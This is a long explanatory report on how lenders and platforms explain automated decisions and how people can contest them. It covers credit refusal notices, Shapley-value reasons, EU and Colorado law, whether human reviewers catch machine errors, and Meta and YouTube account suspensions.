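Both lists are correct. The first explains why the model scored her as riskier than a typical applicant, and the second explains how she differs from people who were narrowly approved. The second may well be more useful to her, since she can pay off some of her debt but can't change how long she has lived at her address.

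Under Regulation B's official comments, a lender whose scoring system gives points for each factor can cite as its reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The average can be that of all applicants, or of those at or slightly above the passing score. If the system simply adds up points, Shapley values measured against the same group's average give exactly these gaps. For a model in which inputs affect each other, the comments allow any method with "substantially similar" results, which leaves a lender plenty of room to argue that its method qualifies.

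A lender could also use its choice of baseline to hide a reason for refusal. If it knew that its vendor's update had started to penalise house moves, it could compare applicants with people it had narrowly approved, and many of its letters would no longer give that reason. There is a good argument that this would break the rule against leaving out a principal reason, because if the borrower had lived at her address for three years, the model would have given her 6% and the lender would have approved her. To prevent this, a regulator could require each lender to choose its baseline in advance, record why, and use it for everyone. Auditors should then try other baselines to see which reasons appear.

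### Reasons she can use

The federal minimum of "length of residence" gives the woman a topic but very little information. Here are some ways in which a lender might put its main reason:

| What the lender writes | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards" | Nothing, and it is too vague for Regulation B |
| "Length of residence" | Guess that she has moved too recently |
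| "You have lived at your address for two months, according to your application" | Check the fact and correct it if it's wrong |
| "With three years at your address, we would have estimated 6% and approved you" | Judge how much it mattered, and dispute whether it should have |
| "With card balances at 30% of your limits, we would have estimated 7% and approved you" | Pay off some debt and apply again |

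Suppose somebody typed two months instead of two years for a borrower's time at her address. If the refusal gives only "length of residence" as the reason, she might assume that the lender wants five years at one address, and never discover the mistake. She would see it at once if the refusal included the recorded figure.

The last two statements in the table are counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened if some fact had been different. They aren't the same as Shapley values. For example, three years at her address would have lowered her estimate by three points, but the Shapley value is 2.5. A counterfactual is probably easier for most people to understand, and a lender can calculate it by running the model once more.

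But a counterfactual is true only of a particular version of the model. By November the vendor in this example was using version 14. If the woman spends the summer paying off her cards because the lender told her this would be enough, it seems unfair to refuse her under a new model. The lender could promise to honour the statement for, say, six months if nothing else in her file gets worse, or at least warn her that it might not do so.

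### The Court of Justice and a €10 phone contract

European law requires more explanation than Regulation B does. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. She asked the agency how it had reached this result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the agency cited trade secrets and told her little.

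On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case (C-203/22) that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to show her how much the result would have changed with different personal data, as the counterfactuals above do.

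The court ruled that a company can't decide alone to withhold an explanation that it thinks would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and may still side with the company. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret, but the court ruled that a country can't settle the question in advance like this.

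This right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore can't always avoid responsibility by pointing out that the lender sent the refusal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies when a deployer relies on a system the Act classes as high-risk, which includes most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. If the decision seriously affects someone in a way she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender must give this explanation even if a vendor built the model. Article 86 doesn't apply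 where other EU law already provides the same right.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. Under the original Act, it applied from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for uses like credit scoring. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, but it covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027, so a borrower who wants an explanation now would do better to use the GDPR.

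### What Colorado will require from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers lending, hiring, housing and several other areas but expressly excludes content moderation, so it won't help a suspended user.

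The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The lender must give notice that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. If it then refuses someone, it has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. It must explain her rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review. She can correct "two months", but she can't demand a correction of the 9%, because the law exempts predictions and scores.

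A version number in each refusal letter would have been valuable in the house-move example. If seven refused borrowers had compared letters and found that version 12 had assessed them all, they would have had a reason to ask what had changed.

The statute doesn't expressly require the lender to give its principal reasons, but it tells the attorney general to write more detailed rules. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require specific reasons and a description of what any human reviewers did. The lender would also have to tell the applicant any score the refusal relied on, the personal data behind that score, and anything the software had inferred about her, such as her social class from her job history and neighbourhood. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that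 a deployer that couldn't explain the principal reasons would not comply with the draft. Colorado would thus extend the principle that the CFPB's circulars set out for credit to many kinds of decision.

The department revised the draft in October and has until January 1 to adopt final rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked that businesses get at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise isn't binding. A lawsuit by xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

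A lender can send one letter instead of two if its federal adverse action notice also contains everything that Colorado requires. The American Financial Services Association (2026), a lenders' trade group, welcomed the draft's guidance on when a federal notice meets that condition. A notice that gave only "length of residence" as the reason and listed the borrower's federal rights would not be enough, because Colorado also requires the lender to describe the software's role.

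The law has two important weaknesses. A lender may withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the borrower it has done so, and the statute has no procedure like the European one for an outsider to weigh the secret against her interests. She also can't sue under the law if the lender ignores it, because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the lender 60 days to fix the violation.

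### An accurate explanation of a bad decision

Suppose the lender follows all these rules and correctly tells the woman that her recent move added 2.5 points to her estimated risk. She still doesn't know whether the lender should have refused her. The Shapley value describes what the model did with her data and contains no information about whether other people like her repaid their loans. It would still be 2.5 if the vendor's update were faulty and moving house predicted nothing about repayment.

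A borrower can't tell from a single notice whether the model refuses one racial group more often than another. A notice that gives "length of residence" as a reason would read the same whether that factor was a fair measure of stability or a proxy for race.

Explanation methods can even mislead people about the model itself. In 2024 Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as Shapley values can be no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves. The woman's case suggests why. Her value of 2.5 comes from comparing two months at an address with three years, so it doesn't show how the model would treat six months. If she reapplied in autumn, the model might give her a lower estimate, the same one or a higher one.

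Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's rules, proposes a better standard in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A person must be able to identify the grounds of the decision, investigate what may be wrong with them, and raise an objection that matters. The Shapley values help the borrower identify the grounds. To investigate them and raise an objection, the borrower also needs the facts the lender used and some evidence that those facts are good grounds for refusing people.

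### Can explanations shift the blame?

Some of the researchers behind the bail surveys think explanations that software produces after a decision could make accountability worse (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022, *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*). We often blame people for acting on bad reasons. If a program seems to give reasons of its own, we may start to see it as something that can deserve blame, and pay less attention to the company that built it. Explanations may also make the program seem more capable, which tends to attract blame as well.

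They also worry that an explanation can make a refusal look like the borrower's own fault, for example when a lender tells her that she would have got the loan with lower card balances. Yet she didn't choose the model or its cutoff, and she may not be able to pay off her cards. The company that designs the explanation could use it to launder responsibility by deliberately emphasising whatever she might have done differently.

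Lima and colleagues base this argument on earlier research and didn't test it. Their first worry fits poorly with *Blaming Humans and Machines*, in which a discriminatory reason increased the blame on people but not on the AI. Their second worry is more plausible because Nguyen's mock jurors often shifted blame to the victim or the user, though explanations played no part in those shifts.

The remedies Lima and colleagues propose are sensible in either case. They would prefer models that people can understand from the start, so that nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. For example, a lender could use a scorecard that adds a fixed number of points for each fact, which a borrower could check by hand. The scorecard might predict defaults slightly less well, and the lender would still have to choose a baseline for its list of reasons, but nobody would dispute how the model had combined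 the borrower's data. They also advise against explanations that present the algorithm as an agent, and recommend testing explanations on the people who will receive them.

### A notice that includes the people

None of the notice rules described here expressly requires a lender to name whoever set the 8% limit. Without this, even a good explanation of the model leaves out the choice that turned an estimate into a refusal. A fuller notice might read:

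> We refused your application for a car loan on May 14. We estimated a 9% risk that you would default, and we refuse applications above 8%. Our head of credit risk approved that limit in January and is responsible for it. The main reason for our estimate was that, according to your application, you had lived at your address for two months. If you had lived there for three years, we would have estimated 6% and approved the loan. Your card balances, at 50% of your limits, and your three recent applications for credit also counted against you. We used version 12 of our vendor's credit model, which we adopted on May 2. If any of these facts is wrong, or you think we should not have counted it, you can write to our lending appeals manager, who has the authority to approve your loan.

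The lender would have to add its address, the vendor's name and the standard federal wording. It should also be ready to explain to anyone who asks why the limit is 8%.

The notice identifies people by their jobs because staff change, and because a borrower has no use for the name of the junior analyst who clicked "confirm". The head of credit risk is the right person to identify for the limit, since she can change it. The appeals manager may be someone else, because the person who set a rule isn't always the best judge of when to make an exception.

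Lenders will object that such letters help people cheat. Someone who learns that three years at an address is enough might falsely claim to have lived there that long, but the lender can ask for proof. If people respond by paying off their cards, the lender should be pleased. Fraud checks are different, because telling a criminal which signal exposed him makes the check useless, and Colorado's law lets a lender withhold that information. Vendors may object that a competitor could reconstruct the model from thousands of these letters. This is possible in theory, but each letter contains only a few estimates about one person, and most borrowers have no reason to give theirs to a competitor.

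The promise in the last paragraph is the easiest to break. If the appeals manager can only run the same model again, she has no real authority to approve the loan, and the lender has told the borrower something false about who can change its decision.

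## Making human review able to change the result

Many laws treat a decision differently when a person took part in it, so a lender can avoid some legal duties by paying an appeals manager to click "confirm" on every refusal. Meaningful human review requires a person with the information, time and authority to change the result, and it costs a lot more.

### Why a person's part matters in law

A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A European directive extended the principle in 1995, and it is now in Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law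 authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Human review is useful because a person can notice something nobody thought of when building the model and can explain her reasons afterwards. But she has to consider the case first, and a company that only has to show that somebody took part has little reason to make sure she does.

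A lot of money can depend on whether a person reviews a decision. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud or because customers had rated them poorly. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says these counted as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and in a Reuters report carried by Euronext it denies ever automating permanent deactivations. If an employee had glanced at each case and approved it, the regulator would have had to show that this didn't count as human intervention.

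Legislators still use the word "solely" in laws on automated decisions. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a California law signed on September 30, 2026 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Business groups complained that the bill contained undefined standards.

### The SCHUFA ruling

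Two companies can also split a decision so that each attributes it to the other. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

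The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 applies to decisions that are solely automated and significantly affect someone. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay, which SCHUFA's software produced automatically. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

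The court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, so each company could send her to the other. Under the ruling, a credit agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, even if the person affected never invokes the prohibition.

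The court gave no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on the score. A bank that refuses 980 of 1,000 people with low scores surely draws strongly on the score, but it is less obvious whether a bank that refuses 600 does.

The ruling gives little help in judging whether a bank employee who checks the refusals is really involved in the decision. She may agree with the score 98% of the time because she never opens the file, or because she reads every file carefully and the score is good. When a lender builds its own model, there is no second company, so everything depends on whether its employee was really involved.

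### How current rules define real involvement

The GDPR doesn't define human involvement. European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 that say it must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a lender could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed an early draft from the member states that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states settled their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still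 have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

The UK has moved from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Since February 5, 2026, most significant automated decisions have been lawful if the company tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful, and these could allow a very quick check to count.

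The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. The rules on automated decisions do not apply to their decisions if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, so a reviewer who never used that opportunity would satisfy the test.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the ordinary test in its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the data behind the decision, and have the discretion to change it. She must do this for every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough, and neither is having designed the system. The company should keep a record of how she was involved. This strict guidance is still a draft, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming. In a May assessment of the draft's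 likely effects, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The draft may also contain a loophole. The ICO doesn't think a system makes a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A lender might argue that this covers a rule to refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would have no right to human intervention.

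California's rules apply from January 1, 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is the clearest definition of the three, but it will seldom help a refused borrower, because the state privacy act behind the rules exempts information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what people put on loan applications.

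| | What makes a person's part count | Main weakness for a refused borrower |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Authority, competence and all the relevant data, according to regulators' guidelines | The regulation itself has no definition |
| UK | Meaningful involvement in each decision | The detailed guidance is a draft, and a minister can change the test |
| California | Understanding the output, analysing it with other information, and authority to change the result | The rules exempt most loan applications |

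None of these rules sets a minimum review time for each file or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Colorado's law applies even if a person makes the final decision, so a lender there has less to gain from adding a nominal reviewer.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

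The most relevant later experiment is reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make hypothetical lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

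Kyra Wilson and colleagues found even stronger deference in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose between job applicants with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were about equally qualified, though, so the experiment shows how easily an AI can sway people who have no strong reason to disagree with it, not whether they would miss a clear mistake.

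In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. After ten practice scans, these ratings were clearly wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

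Giving reviewers an explanation doesn't reliably stop them from trusting the system too much. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025) and found that explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. A loan analyst who is shown a list of Shapley values may therefore become more confident in the system's decision without checking it more carefully.

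### When people improve the results

The best case for human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A program gives each report a risk score, but for a time a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers during this period were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

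In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues looked at four years of decisions from the same hotline. If the workers had always followed the program, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases they took up would have been 20 percentage points. Their own decisions reduced it to 9.

These workers had information from the call that the program didn't use, an advantage many loan reviewers lack. An analyst who sees only the score and the data behind it can't add much. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a related pattern across 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI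 was stronger.

Overrides can also make results worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A lender with an accurate model could reasonably object that compulsory review would replace good estimates with bad hunches. The case for review is strongest when reviewers look for information the model couldn't have, instead of making their own guess about who will repay. For example, a reviewer who reads the tenancy agreement can see that somebody typed "two months" instead of "two years", an error that even an accurate model can't detect.

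### A test with planted errors

Suppose a reviewer gets 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. An auditor includes 100 wrong refusals among 1,000 of these files. The reviewer reverses 12 refusals, 10 of which were wrong, so she has caught 10% of the errors and left 90 in place.

The reviewer apparently recognises errors when she finds them but doesn't have time to find many. Ten of her 12 reversals were right, whereas 12 files chosen at random would have contained only one error on average. If the lender later blames her for the 90 errors she missed, she will be in a moral crumple zone.

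Without the auditor, the lender would know only that she reversed 1.2% of refusals. Three very different reviewers could have the same rate:

| | Errors in 1,000 refusals | Refusals reversed | Errors caught | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried reviewer | 100 | 12 | 10 | 10% |
| Careful reviewer with a better model | 10 | 12 | 10 | 100% |
| Reviewer who picks at random | 100 | 12 | about 1 | about 1% |

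The 1.2% reversal rate is consistent with both a rubber-stamp review and a model that is hardly ever wrong. A high reversal rate is no more informative, because a reviewer who reversed half of the refusals at random would catch about 50 errors but also approve about 450 people the lender was right to refuse.

The lender can't tell from its ordinary records whether a refusal was right, because a loan it never made has no outcome. To test its reviewers, it needs files for which it already knows the right answer. An auditor could take an old application that the lender approved and change "three years" at an address to "two months", but leave the tenancy agreement with the real date in the file. If the model now refuses the application, the auditor puts it in the reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches the error. Airports test security staff in a similar way, with software that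 inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The reviewer mustn't be able to tell which files are planted, and errors shouldn't be much more common than usual. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, but 30% when only 1% did. A test full of errors would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. The queue also needs refusals the auditor knows are correct, so nobody can score well by reversing everything.

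Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If she catches 10 of 100, her true rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. If she catches one of 10, it could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, which is too wide a range to be much use.

The lender can use a reliable catch rate to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If they correct *r* real errors and catch a share *c* of the planted ones, the total number of real errors is roughly *r*/*c*. Suppose they correct 40 real errors in a month and catch 10% of the planted ones. There were probably about 400 real errors, so the lender left about 360 wrongful refusals uncorrected.

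Planting errors works only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. A typing mistake is suitable because the evidence is in one file. The vendor's update that penalised house moves is different because each refusal might look reasonable by itself, so somebody has to compare many files and complaints to find the problem.

### What a rule can require

A rule can turn these findings into duties that an auditor can check.

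| Requirement | What an auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | The reviewer can see the model's inputs, its main reasons and the applicant's documents, and can contact the applicant |
| Time | Logs of how long reviewers spend on each file, and catch rates with shorter and longer reviews |
| Authority to reverse | Reversals that took effect, and who, if anyone, blocked others |
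| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets, bonuses and paperwork that don't favour confirming a refusal |
| Published test results | The share of planted errors caught, the number of correct refusals reversed, and who designed the test |

The penalty is easy to overlook because nobody has to threaten the reviewer. Her manager will see the loss if she reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, but nobody will know if she confirms a wrong refusal. If reversing a decision means filling in a ten-minute form and confirming it takes one click, a reviewer with 96 seconds will also tend to confirm. Managers should judge her on the planted files, where both kinds of mistake are visible.

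Giving reviewers enough time is the most expensive requirement. At 12 minutes a file, a reviewer can handle 40 a day, so the lender would need seven or eight people instead of one. It could save money by concentrating on doubtful cases. In the earlier example, the lender refused 3,000 people, of whom 800 had estimated risks between 8% and 10%. Reviewing all 3,000 would take 600 hours, and reviewing the 800 would take 160. But a missed payment recorded in error could raise a good borrower's estimated risk to 20%, so the lender should also review any refusal in which the applicant disputes a fact. It should treat the remaining refusals as automated decisions and tell applicants so.

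The lender shouldn't design its own test, because it could plant errors that anyone would notice. An independent auditor should choose the errors, and a regulator could supply ready-made test files to small lenders.

A rule could also treat every refusal as solely automated unless the lender can show that its reviewers catch a reasonable share of errors, with the regulator setting that share for each kind of decision. A lender could then no longer avoid the safeguards required for automated refusals by paying someone to click "confirm". If its reviewers caught too few errors, say 10%, it could give them more time, or stop claiming that a person made the decision and provide those safeguards.

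## Explaining and appealing flagged posts and suspended accounts

A platform could plant errors to test its reviewers, just as a lender could, but most of its decisions never reach a reviewer. A lender that refuses 3,000 applicants can have somebody read every file, but YouTube's users upload about 500 hours of video every minute, according to Low End Mac's *YouTube restores CyberCPU Tech's videos but not for Greg Hrutkay or Britec09* (2025). To check it all as it arrived, YouTube would need 30,000 people watching at every moment, or about 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

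Platforms also write their own rules and can change them overnight. In the United States, Section 230 and the First Amendment mostly leave them free to do so, and no federal law requires a platform to tell a user why it suspended her. Texas and Florida passed laws that would have required some explanations. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the challenges to those laws back to lower courts, but indicated that a platform's choices about its main feed are protected speech.

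A platform can at least restore a post that it removed by mistake. A suspension is more serious because it can cut a user off from her friends and customers, and from the posts and messages she would need to show that she did nothing wrong.

### The suspensions of 2025

In June 2025 Meta acknowledged that a "technical error" was wrongly suspending some Facebook Groups. The BBC report *There is a problem Facebook and Instagram users complain of account bans* describes people who then said the problem was much wider. Many had lost their personal accounts because Meta accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The title of the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* suggests that some also feared a criminal investigation.

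Meta told users that it would review their accounts if they appealed, and ban them permanently if the appeal failed. A journalist's enquiry seemed to work better than an appeal. Meta restored one man's account within hours of the BBC raising his case, and apologised to him.

Meta denied that there was a wider problem, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*. Arise News' *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations* reports that Meta said it used both AI and people to enforce its rules, but wouldn't confirm whether its automated systems had caused the bans. In South Korea, the chair of a National Assembly committee said Meta had acknowledged that it might have wrongly suspended people there.

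Meta also changed its rules that summer. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) explains that from July 18 Meta could disable an account for liking or saving content that exploits children, whereas its earlier guidelines mentioned only restricting some features. The BBC asked how the changes had affected the bans but got no answer. The new rules can't explain the first bans, because Meta was already banning people in early June. A software fault, a looser threshold or hurried reviewers could all have produced the same complaints, and only Meta's records would show which it was.

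### Suspensions in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation firms. It promised that people would still "play a key role" in its most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, learned that Meta had flagged their accounts for deletion. The accounts had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, and a week later it rejected her appeal. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." This was at best misleading, because people in the EU can take such disputes to an outside body, and a platform has to mention this when it rejects an appeal.

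Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney's group, JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. Meta's spokesman said that its older tools, not the new AI, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The new AI may therefore not be at fault, but Meta also chose the older tools and designed the appeals process.

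When Ann Austin's arts platform in Hamburg, PRAZZLE Arts, lost its Instagram page, she paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support. She reached an employee once, who couldn't help her, which is how an accountability sink works. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) tells her story and that of a journalist in Berlin, who clicked on the appeal link and read that Meta was already checking his documents, though he hadn't sent any. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether a person always reviews such appeals, but the company didn't answer.

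Meta gave a fuller explanation after it suspended the account of No Kings on October 17, the day the movement held protests against President Trump across the United States. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers couldn't post for at least another two hours, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). That evening, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the suspension an error and said that posting, sharing or commenting very often can trigger automated systems.

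Stone later gave a different cause. He said a tool built on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags so quickly that it looked like a bot, and this "caused our automated protections to incorrectly take the No Kings Instagram account offline" (Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*). Deccan Chronicle (2026) also put the blame on the tool in its headline, *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension*. Stone apologised and admitted the error. But Meta had decided how much reading is suspicious and had let software take a large public account offline without anyone checking first.

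### YouTube denies that it was the AI

In the autumn of 2025, YouTube denied that AI was involved in its removal of technical tutorials, according to Belanger (2025), in *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials*. YouTube had removed the videos as supposedly dangerous after allowing them for years, including some on getting around the installation requirements of Windows 11. The creators suspected AI, partly because they couldn't find a way to get a person to look at their appeals.

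YouTube restored one creator's videos and said that its "initial actions" were not automated. It's FOSS's *YouTube Goes Bonkers, Removes Windows 11 Bypass Tutorials* notes that this could mean the removals, the rejected appeals or both. It also asks how a human reviewer could have decided that a Windows tutorial might get somebody killed. Even if people made these decisions, YouTube still had to explain why, just as it would if AI had made them.

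The same three questions apply to each of these disputes:

| | Who set the rule and threshold? | Who could reverse the result? | Who answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2025 bans | Meta | Staff at Meta, who sometimes did so after a journalist asked | The press office, which denied a wider problem |
| YouTube's tutorials | YouTube | Staff at YouTube, who restored one creator's videos before others' | YouTube, which denied that its "initial actions" were automated |
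| No Kings | Meta | Staff at Meta, within about 90 minutes | A named spokesman, who apologised and gave two different causes |

The companies responded to journalists in all three cases. Most suspended users will never get press coverage, so they need a right to an answer without it.

### The statement of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to platforms of all kinds since February 2024, gives users several such rights. Suppose a woman in Vienna writes to a friend, "I'll kill you if you're late again," and a platform suspends her account under its rule against threats.

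Article 17 requires the platform to send her a statement of reasons. It must cover:

- what the platform did, and for how long
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision
- which law or rule she broke, and why the post broke it
- how she can challenge the decision.

The statement must be as specific as reasonably possible. "You broke our Community Standards" isn't enough if the platform could say which post broke which rule. The user is also entitled to learn whether software was involved in her suspension, which Meta wouldn't confirm to journalists in 2025. But Article 17 doesn't require the platform to reveal its threshold, who chose it or how often it leads to mistakes.

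Meta says its notices comply. Ströbele Romero found that in them Meta often accuses users of breaking a rule without naming it. Germany's DSA regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about restrictions without a proper explanation, and opened 26 proceedings, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026).

### A complaint that software can't decide alone

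Under Article 20, the woman in Vienna has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform may not decide it solely by automated means. US law gives suspended users no protection this strong. But supervising a decision doesn't clearly require anyone to read the complaint, and a reviewer who does read it may defer to the software.

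The reviewer also needs new information. In October 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, reached the preliminary view that people appealing Facebook and Instagram decisions couldn't explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. Under those limits, the woman in Vienna could not have shown that her friend replied with a laughing emoji, and even a careful reviewer would have seen only the words the classifier had flagged.

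The European Commission made Meta's promises to fix this legally binding on November 30, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). It must also let people report illegal content within two clicks, down from 11 to 20.

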